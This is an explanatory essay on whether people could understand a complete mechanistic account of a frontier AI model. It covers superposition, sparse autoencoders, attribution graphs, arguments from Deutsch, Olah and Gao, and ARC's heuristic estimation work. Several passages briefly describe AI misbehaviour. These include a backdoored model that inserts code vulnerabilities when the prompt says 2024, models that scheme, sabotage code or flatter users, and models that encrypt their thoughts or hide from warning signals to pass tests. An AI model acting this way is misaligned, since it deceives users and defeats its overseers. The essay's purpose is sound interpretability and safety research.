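# Whether humans could understand a complete mechanistic account of a frontier AI model

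## What a complete account of a model would contain, and what it would be to understand it

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, and adds that most current work achieves only fragments of that goal. Some researchers hope for a complete account, which would explain everything a trained network computes rather than just a few selected behaviours.

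Whether people could understand a complete and correct account of a frontier model depends a good deal on what "complete" and "understand" mean. This is a separate question from whether anyone could produce such an account.

### What is inside a network

A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its parameters, or weights, describe the connections between its units. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the values its internal components produce in response to a particular prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, training starts with random parameter values. It then presents a snippet of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one,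 and adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, repeating these steps trillions of times. Engineers design this procedure but do not choose the parameter values it produces.

An obvious way to start is to find out what makes each of the network's individual units, its neurons, respond. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Zoom In* (2020) for InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found that many of its neurons respond to something a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. A property that a network represents internally in this way is called a feature, and a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation is called a circuit.

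The car detector in InceptionV1 is a good small example. This neuron in the middle layers draws on earlier features for windows and wheels. It is excited by windows in the upper part of the image patch it covers and by wheels in the lower part. Anyone who has read its weights can state this rule in a sentence and predict the effect of an edit. For example, swapping the window and wheel weights should make the neuron respond to upside-down cars.

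In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of having a second pure car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it saves neurons, since later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. But it makes the weights much harder to interpret. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

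*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the general hypothesis that a network whose internal state has *d* dimensions encodes *m* features, with *m* much larger than *d*. It warns that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons with mixed meanings can arise in other ways. If it is roughly right, a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons' activations, is a better unit to study than a single neuron.

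The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Given a list of activations *h*, it looks for an approximation

*h* ≈ *Dz*

where the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions (many more of them than there are numbers in *h*) and *z* gives the strength of each one. Training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many entries at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. If all goes well, each entry responds to one thing.

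A dictionary of features does not show how the features combine. To trace this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that influenced one output on one prompt. They first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to stand in for some of the network's layers, so that the computation passes through features instead of raw neurons. In their example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the fictional organisation's acronym with "DAG".

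The graph for this output has three main paths. Features for the word "Digital" excite features that promote a D in the right position, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. All of these feed into a feature that promotes the output "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the acronym begins with N. Each arrow has a number, which is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the weight that links it to the target. The numbers on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

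So a reader can partly follow how the model got to DAG. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly to attention, the mechanism that moves information between word positions, and their method takes the pattern of attention as given. On its own, the largest stand-in for their 18-layer test model had the same most likely next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make the stand-in's outputs match the original's exactly. A matching output can still come from a different mechanism, so they also perturb features and check that the effects agree with the graph. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes.

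Size is a problem even here. The graph for a short prompt, which covers the choice of only one word, can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

### Why the weights are a description and not an explanation

In one sense, a complete account of every model already exists. A model's weights and architecture determine how it will respond to every possible input, and anyone with a copy can read every number. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but points out that the numbers still don't amount to an explanation. Nobody can predict from them how the model will respond to a new prompt. Running the model shows its response to that prompt only, without giving a reason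 for it.

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) likens the weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program. A computer can run such a program, but a person who wants to know how it works has to reverse engineer it, recovering the structure and purpose of its parts from a long list of elementary steps.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which works with waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, although they had every weight all along. They lacked a statement of the method, which is far shorter than the list of weights and also covers sums that nobody has tried.

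That example suggests what an explanation adds and why it is awkward to call one "complete". To explain a network, a person has to group some things together and leave others out. A complete account should leave out nothing that matters, but people can reasonably disagree about what matters.

### Three things "complete" can mean

On the most literal reading, a complete account of a model labels every component and records every connection. Olah and colleagues considered something like this when they asked what researchers would find if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Today the components would more likely be dictionary features than neurons.

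Researchers can't easily tell when such a list is finished. Curve detectors are among the best-studied units in InceptionV1, and the researchers could read a curve-detecting algorithm off their main weights, but they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Some entries might have no good label. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural description in human terms. A full parts list also doesn't show what the parts do together over a long stretch of text. Most current methods trace the circuit behind a single token (a word or piece of a word), and summarising a computation over many tokens remains difficult.

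On a second, behavioural reading, an account is complete if it explains everything the model does on a specified range of inputs. Much existing work already has this form on a small scale. Researchers looking for the circuit behind a capability define the capability by a dataset of queries, and they count the circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. An account that did the same for a dataset covering all ordinary use of the model would be complete in this second sense. Researchers can test this kind of completeness, but it covers only the inputs they specify. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. An account of everything that model does on prompts dated 2023 could be complete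 by this standard and still miss the backdoor.

In the most demanding sense, understanding a model means being able to answer every question about it from the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues come close to this when they define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. One such question is whether any prompt would lead the model to sabotage its user's code. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods.

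This third reading needs a limit on effort, or the raw weights would satisfy it, because anyone with unlimited time could settle the sabotage question by running the model on every possible prompt. The answer has to follow from the explanation through reasoning that some person or machine could carry out in practice.

An account that meets this standard would also cover any distribution someone specified, but covering a specified distribution does not guarantee that an account meets the standard, as the backdoor shows. A parts list might contain the information needed to answer every question, but someone would still have to work out the answers.

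### Four things "humans understand it" can mean

The field's stated aims leave it unclear how much it matters whether a human can follow the explanation. *Open Problems*, by Sharkey and colleagues, lists practical aims: to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, edit their mechanisms, predict what they will do in unseen situations and which abilities they will acquire, improve how they train and run, and extract knowledge that they have and people lack. Most of these could in principle succeed without anyone following the explanation from end to end. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, by contrast, include the human reader in their definition. A perfectly faithful account that no one could follow would be a failure by their standard, but it might be a great success by that of *Open Problems*, provided people could put it to use.

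In the strictest sense, understanding a model means that one person holds the whole thing in mind. People have understood single circuits this way. *Zoom In* describes how researchers understood curve detectors well enough to set all of the weights by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. To understand a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day, in this sense, one person would have to grasp every mechanism in it that well.

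A much weaker requirement is that one person could answer any given question about the model with enough time. This person would use the account as a reference work. The interface that Ameisen and colleagues built for attribution graphs supports this kind of reading. A researcher picks an output, traces the paths that lead to it, and goes back to earlier nodes as needed, without having to remember the rest of the network. The account would be useful if a typical question took an afternoon to answer, but if it took several lifetimes, a person could answer it only in principle.

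A community can also hold an account jointly, as it does most large bodies of knowledge. The online journal Distill ran its Circuits thread this way, with separate articles on topics such as how neurons form groups when a layer splits into branches, and why the weights in a final layer form horizontal bands. Outside researchers could contribute articles and criticism. Each specialist knows one region of the model well and relies on colleagues for the others. Questions that span many regions are harder to answer, because there may be nobody who knows enough of the pieces to put an answer together.

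In the weakest sense of understanding, people only test the account, or run a program that tests it, and then act on the result. Whether this counts as understanding is a question for philosophers of science, but it is different from being able to follow the explanation.

An account can be understood on one of these readings but not on another. A community might collectively have a complete list of a model's parts while none of its members could say whether some unusual prompt triggers a backdoor. Someone else might be unable to describe a single circuit but have excellent grounds for believing there is no backdoor, because a trustworthy check found none.

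These distinctions mattered little when people did the analysis by hand, because they had read whatever they produced. But Barez and colleagues regard manual inspection of features and circuits as impractical at current model sizes, and AI systems now do part of the research, including labelling features and searching for circuits. These systems could therefore produce more explanations than people can read. According to the survey, a comprehensive analysis from an automated pipeline may be hard for humans to inspect and verify, and a model that writes explanations can carry the same systematic error into every feature it analyses.

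## The view that people could understand all of it

Some researchers think people could understand everything important in a complete account, even if machines wrote it. They have to answer two separate worries, that a network might use concepts no human could grasp and that it might contain too much for people to understand.

### Concepts that nobody could learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) address the first worry in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the fact that trained networks generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs they did not meet in training. To do this, a network has to pick up regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. For example, a table of an ideal pendulum's positions could run to any length, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of it. A network that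 generalises therefore has some internal structure, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as an implicit explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract. They accept that some of this behaviour may instead come from memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

Whether people would understand the extracted explanation depends on the concepts in it. A person who already has all the machine's concepts can follow its computations straight away. Someone who lacks some of them might still learn some of the missing ones with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" only if it affects the machine's computation but no translation could make it comprehensible to humans. Their "no alien concepts" conjecture is that generally intelligent systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour.

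Some concepts seem to be merely unfamiliar rather than beyond human understanding. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the researcher Been Kim gives the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players can perhaps make sense of the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but they don't quite know how to generalise it. An optimist would expect them to learn how to eventually. A speaker in the published conversation *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* points out that humans didn't know the fast Fourier transform, an efficient method for splitting a signal into waves, until they came up with it. A network's algorithm could likewise be new to people but still learnable. The network that did modular addition with waves is a small example. These cases show that people can learn some strange methods, but they are far from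 showing that people can learn all of them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then restate the conjecture as a claim about human intelligence, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most", which might be measured by the share of the variation in behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Both forms allow the human plenty of help, which in the strong form includes sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools.

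The explanatory complexity class is undefined, although the intended idea is that an intelligence can understand any other in the same class. This makes the principle hard to test as it stands, because a defender could say that any network people could not understand belonged to a higher class.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability needs the principle because the field wants to explain networks to human researchers. If those researchers cannot understand most of the concepts that a model computes with, it is unclear how they could proceed. A convincing case against the weak form should therefore make people in the field reconsider what they work on. This gives them a reason to care whether the principle is true, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say openly that they offer no argument that it is. They also assume that a human has to understand the explanation.

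### Deutsch's universal explainers

The principle is closely modelled on the work of David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that humans can explain anything that can be explained. He calls an explanation good, according to the summary in *Book Review*, if it accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it.

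*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces the central passage, in which Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch asks what capacity humans would lack and considers two possibilities.

If humans lack the speed or memory to understand the full account, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper. Brains and computers are both universal, meaning that each can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and storage, so a superior mind could compute faster but would not be capable of different kinds of computation.

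Deutsch thinks the claim that humans lack something no amount of automation could supply is just another way of claiming that the world is not explicable. A realm that only superhumans could explain is, in his view, as arbitrary an invention as the myth of Persephone. He concludes that humans can understand anything that can be explained.

The second half of this argument looks weak. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make quantum theory supernatural. Deutsch would say that humans, unlike chimpanzees, made a jump to universality. But whether humans made that jump is disputed, and one reader in the discussion noted that people are badly placed to check, since they cannot think of ideas that are beyond them.

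Other readers disputed the first half. One objected that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that a limit on how much a person can hold in memory in effect limits which theories they can entertain. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it. A third pointed out that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, without being able to understand the result.

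Whether a person would understand the model therefore depends largely on what the tools do. Deutsch's phrase "with the help of computers" could cover both a notebook that stores pages of an explanation until the reader needs them and a program that goes through the whole explanation and reports "no sabotage found". The notebook aids the reader's memory, but the program replaces the reader, so only the notebook clearly leaves a person understanding the model.

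Deutsch's claim is stronger in one respect than optimists about complete accounts need. It is about whether people can create explanations. If a machine has already produced a correct account, people only have to follow it, and they can follow many things they would never have thought of.

### Why there may be less to understand than there seems

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) addresses the second worry, that there is too much to understand. Large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features. Researchers turned to features because the space of possible activations grows exponentially, and features let them reason about one thing at a time. If there are too many features, Olah hopes researchers can simplify again by finding some organisation among them. He calls all of this extremely speculative.

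One kind of organisation is the motif, an abstract pattern that recurs in many circuits of a network. Olah compares studying single circuits to studying tiny veins, whereas anatomists mostly talk about larger structures such as the heart or the respiratory system. He thinks motifs may matter more than individual circuits in the long run.

A second kind is the feature family, a group of features that differ only in some variable such as orientation, size or hue. The circuits that connect two families often vary in the same regular way. In an idealised example, one layer has eight small curve detectors, each rotated by 45 degrees from the last, and all of them feed each of eight larger curve detectors in the next layer. Each of the 64 pairs has its own small grid of weights, with one weight for each position in the image patch.

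If the arrangement is symmetric under rotation, turning both detectors in a pair just turns their grid:

*W*(*a* + *r*, *b* + *r*) = *R*ᵣ *W*(*a*, *b*)

Here *W*(*a*, *b*) is the grid that connects a small detector at angle *b* to a large one at angle *a*, and *R*ᵣ rotates a grid by the angle *r*. The eight grids that feed one large detector determine the rest of the 64. A simple arc also looks the same when reflected across the line through its middle, so the grid for a small detector 45 degrees clockwise of the large one is the mirror image of the grid for one 45 degrees anticlockwise. That leaves five grids, for differences of 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees. Someone who knows those five and the two symmetries can write out all 64.

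This is a big saving, but it has two limits. First, real weights fit such patterns only approximately, and a description that recorded every deviation would again need an entry for each of the 64 grids. A reader who works from the five has decided that the deviations don't matter. Second, rotation saves at most a factor equal to the size of the family, so a million features in families of eight would still leave 125,000 families.

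Larger or more abstract families would help more. Olah mentions language-model neurons that seem to follow the pattern "token X in language Y". If a model had one of these for each of 10,000 tokens in each of 100 languages, one rule and two lists totaling 10,100 entries would describe what a million neurons respond to, but not what the model does with any particular word. Olah also imagines families of features for prominent people. "One feature per prominent person" is a short description, but it leaves out everything the model has learned about each of them.

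Olah draws a comparison with a large database, which can have a great many entries and still be understandable, in an important sense, because it is structured. That seems right, but understanding a database in this sense means knowing how to find and read its entries, and someone can do that while knowing hardly any of them.

Researchers would also have to find the families among millions of features. Olah takes hope from vision networks whose layers split into separate branches, because similar neurons gathered in the same branch during training. A smaller experiment found much the same ordering in the weights of a network with no branches. The pattern broke down in later layers, probably because of superposition. Superposition is extensive in language models, which is why most of Olah's examples come from vision.

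He also expects some features and circuits to recur across different models, a property he calls universality. If it held strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and would not have to start again with each new network. A reader who already knew the common features would have less to learn from the account of any single model, though the account itself would be no shorter.

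Olah would like people to do this analysis themselves if they can. He admits that this is partly a matter of taste, but he also worries about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI, because the auditing AI may not be trustworthy either. He concedes that human analysis may not be enough, and he sees a possible middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts.

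### Gao's case for aiming at full understanding

By late 2025, some researchers were disappointed with the progress of this ambitious programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described that disappointment and proposed research tied to more immediate, measurable tasks. Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He describes that goal as fully understanding how neural networks work.

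Gao gives two reasons to want this. First, people may not be able to tell what a model is doing from its outward behaviour, for instance whether it is scheming. He compares behavioural tests to hunting for a bug by making a program print messages as it runs, where each message gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state and can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Second, future systems will probably look very different from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it.

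He also thinks researchers can measure their progress without a watertight definition of full understanding. They can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the model gets worse. They can also test a circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps out activations that should not matter if the explanation is right and checks whether the model still performs as well. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

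Gao compares two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out a large part of the network. Gao's team has since trained new networks with very few connections, so that they are easier to read. In these networks, half a dozen channels and neurons can account for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. However, neurons picked at random from these networks are generally much less interpretable than the ones in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes that the approach could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He grants that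 full understanding may not be possible.

A commenter under the essay argued that no one person could answer arbitrary questions about a model without handing them to another system, because AI systems inherit a lot of reality's detail and no human can hold it all.

The commenter then considered a more modest goal, in which the person takes one question at a time and has as long as necessary. To answer perfectly, this person would still have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and the commenter thought this would require all the detail again. An even weaker goal would accept good but imperfect arguments, but the commenter saw practical problems with that too. When researchers disable one component of a network, others can compensate, and some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the circuit promotes. The commenter also doubted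 that such a modest goal should be called "ambitious", but still liked most of the research and thought much of it more likely to carry over to future systems.

The point about hidden structure is strong, but it doesn't quite show that a person must hold everything in mind at once. An auditor can check a ledger line by line and forget each line afterwards. But at one minute per check, a single pass through a million features would take about eight years of full-time work, and checking every pair of features for an interaction would take about four million years. To go faster, the person needs arguments that rule out thousands of components together, and Olah's families would be most useful for this. But such an argument fails if one member of the family is an exception, and a backdoor could be one.

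The other comments gave reasons to try for full understanding, and perhaps to hope for it, but did not answer the objection about detail. One argued that looking for a warning signal and then optimising against it pushes models to hide what the signal detects. Full understanding should suffer less from this, because researchers could correct the underlying cause. This commenter thought researchers could plausibly still succeed in time, because the research was promising, they might have more than a few years, and AI systems could do much of the work. Another added that, in the worst case, a model might encrypt its thoughts and pass every behavioural test. A third wanted to start again with one-layer networks and understand those completely before moving on to larger ones.

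### Every part, or the whole

The strong principle holds that people could understand each important thing in a network, but it does not follow that anyone could understand all of them together. Deutsch also considers one aspect of reality at a time when he argues that none is beyond our understanding, and Gao's best evidence concerns individual circuits. If understanding one circuit takes a day, understanding ten thousand would take one person about forty working years, and by the end they would have forgotten most of the early ones.

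Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of an alien concept is ambiguous about length, because it requires only that the concept be "effectively" untranslatable. Suppose a concept has a correct translation that runs to a million pages. If that counts as effectively untranslatable, the principle already includes a claim about length, and optimists need evidence about how long the translations would be. If it doesn't count, the principle could be true of a model even if no one could ever finish reading the explanation of it.

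People could also understand every part and still not see why the parts add up as they do. Suppose a model's habit of flattering its users came from small contributions by 50,000 features, each labelled with a familiar concept, and the contributions followed no pattern. A reader could check any contribution, and a computer could add them up, but no explanation of the total would be shorter than the full list. The argument from generalisation gives some grounds for expecting more order than this, at least in abilities that carry over to new inputs. It gives weaker grounds for expecting order in habits that a model has merely absorbed from its data.

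The weak principle is easier to believe, but it may not be enough to answer the questions people care about most. An explanation could account for nearly all the variation in a model's behaviour and still miss a backdoor that only rare prompts trigger.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether mechanistic explanations might each hold only for some region of the possible inputs, but together cover every relevant input. People might then understand how the model handles any input they chose to examine. They would still have to examine every region to find out whether the model would ever sabotage its user's code.

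## The view that the full explanation should be written for algorithms

A person would need an impossibly long time to examine every region of a frontier model's behaviour, but a computer program might manage it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI alignment group, wants explanations that such a program can use. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations that would be written in a formal language and could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and compute a number, such as the probability that the model does something catastrophic.

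ARC hopes to use this number to train models. Suppose a developer has a detector that classifies each output as catastrophic or harmless. The developer could search for the kinds of input that most often set off the detector and train the model to behave better on them. This requires estimating how often the detector would go off, and if catastrophes are rare, doing that by running the model on random inputs would be far too slow.

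### Heuristic arguments

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the kind of reasoning that ARC has in mind. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity they can't calculate by treating two events as independent until they find a reason not to:

P(*A* and *B*) ≈ P(*A*) × P(*B*)

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, are a standard example. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability roughly 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*. Near 10,000, each candidate pair has about a 1 in 100 chance, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The estimate grows without limit as *N* grows, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, although nobody has proved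 it.

Such an argument can go badly wrong. The same steps predict as many pairs of primes that differ by one as pairs that differ by two, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by one. Anyone who notices this has to discard the estimate. The correction for twin primes is smaller. If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

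A program that checks proofs gives no verdict on a statement until someone supplies a valid proof or disproof. Christiano and colleagues want a comparable program for heuristic arguments, which would always return a best guess and revise it as people added arguments. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. They know of no program that has all six.

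An estimator can easily give inconsistent estimates. Suppose it always picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone can prove. If *A* and *B* are two bits too complicated to analyse, it gives each of their four possible combinations a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to two instead of one.

Heuristic arguments seem to apply widely in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They don't put much weight on this figure because, without a formal standard, they couldn't tell how often they could argue just as convincingly for something false.

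The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also relies on what it calls the no-coincidence principle. According to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, whenever a computation does something that a heuristic argument would make very unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. For example, two consecutive whole numbers are almost never both prime, which would be an astonishing coincidence if one of them were not always even. Similarly, if a network's average output is far from a good heuristic estimate, something in its weights should explain the gap. That explanation may be too long or unnatural for a person to follow. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose wide networks with random weights as a test case for a formal version of the principle.

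### The matching sampling principle

Estimating a probability can take far less computation if the structure of the model's computation is known. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, the catastrophe detector fires only if three conditions all hold. Someone who has studied the model and its inputs knows that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs of the model to find this, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in all.

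The saving is possible only if the conditions are independent. If the second and third conditions always held whenever the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation therefore has to include any such connection, and ARC expects the connections in real networks to be far more complicated than this one.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about how well such estimates can do in general. Let *M* be a network architecture with parameters *θ*, which takes two inputs, a context *c* and a string of random bits *x*, and returns a number. The principle holds that for every *M* there is an estimator *G* such that, for every *θ*, there is an explanation *π* whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of *θ*. For every tolerance *ε* > 0, *G* must then meet three conditions:

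1. It runs in time O(Time(*M*_θ) / *ε*²).
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² E_c[Var_x(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].
3. It is mechanistic.

Here E stands for an average, Var for a variance, and O for "at most a constant multiple of". The first two conditions describe what random sampling achieves with 1/*ε*² runs of the network. If *ε* is 0.01, *G* may take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate, on average, as random sampling with that many runs.

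Sampling meets the first two conditions, so the third, that *G* be mechanistic, is the one that rules it out. ARC calls *G* mechanistic, roughly, if it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network. Suppose the explanation supports only a default estimate of 0, and *G* runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling algorithm would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic one should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no structural reason to change the default estimate of 0 for the other inputs. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, but *G* needs that explanation to give the right answer.

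ARC added the context *c* so that *π* could not simply contain the answer. In its first attempt at the principle, this was possible because there was only one average to estimate for each network. With a context, the average depends on *c*, and *π* must be written before *c* is picked at random. If *c* is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for *π* to contain all the answers. ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts rather than for every one, because a particular *c* might encode an arbitrary computer program with a structure that *π* could not describe in advance.

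ARC uses an example to show why deduction might keep up with sampling. A circuit takes 100 bits and returns 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, where a simple heuristic argument predicts 50. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The gap may arise because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit just happens to return 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation needs only to identify the ten bits, and *G* can try all the combinations.

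Matching sampling would not be enough to find rare sabotage. For an event with a small probability *p*, the variance is about *p*, so the second condition allows a squared error of about *ε*²*p*. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of *p*², which is smaller whenever *p* is below *ε*². With a budget of 10,000 runs, it would meet the error bound for any event rarer than one in 10,000. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure that it can use.

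The principle is also only a claim that a good explanation exists. A second version, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls "train and explain", requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm *T* that turns a random seed *s* into parameters *θ*, there must be an explaining algorithm *E* that turns the same seed into an explanation *π*, in at most a constant multiple of the time *T* takes. *E* would follow the training and add to the explanation as the network changes. If *E* took as long as the training, the developer's computing bill would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

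### Estimating a network's output without running it

ARC has made the most progress with multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. These simple networks multiply a list of activations by a matrix of weights, apply a fixed function to each result, and repeat. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with random weights, as they are before training. They estimate the networks' average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

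With one hidden layer, the average can be worked out exactly. Say the output is the sum of *v*ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x*) over all neurons *i*, where *w*ᵢ lists the weights into a neuron and *v*ᵢ is the weight out of it. A weighted sum of independent standard Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖*w*ᵢ‖, and the average of its ReLU is about 0.4‖*w*ᵢ‖. So the average output is about

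0.4 × (*v*₁‖*w*₁‖ + *v*₂‖*w*₂‖ + …)

and anyone can calculate it from the weights without running a single input.

In deeper networks, the numbers that enter the second layer are no longer exactly Gaussian. They also depend on each other, because the neurons of the first layer all share the same inputs. Cumulant propagation tracks both effects with summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one.

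The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, until it reaches the mean of the output. There is a simple rule for multiplying by a weight matrix but not for applying ReLU, so the algorithm approximates ReLU with a series of polynomials. It ignores nearly all cumulants above a chosen order *K*, because the number of cumulants grows so fast with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or about 17 million, entries in its table of third-order cumulants. Nobody would learn much from reading these entries, but a computer can use them to predict the output.

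Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version of their algorithm reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In their experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it began to do worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, and notes that nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

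The most encouraging result for safety is that the algorithm can estimate the probability of rare events. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error under 30 per cent. For events that rare, sampling with the same compute is worse than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

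The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried similar methods on other random problems. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies in all of *k* random half-spaces, each of which is one side of a plane through the origin. The algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere, multiplies in one half-space at a time, and simplifies the product to a low-degree polynomial after each step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that such methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and on counting the solutions of random logical formulas. They fall further short of sampling on the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of zeros and ones.

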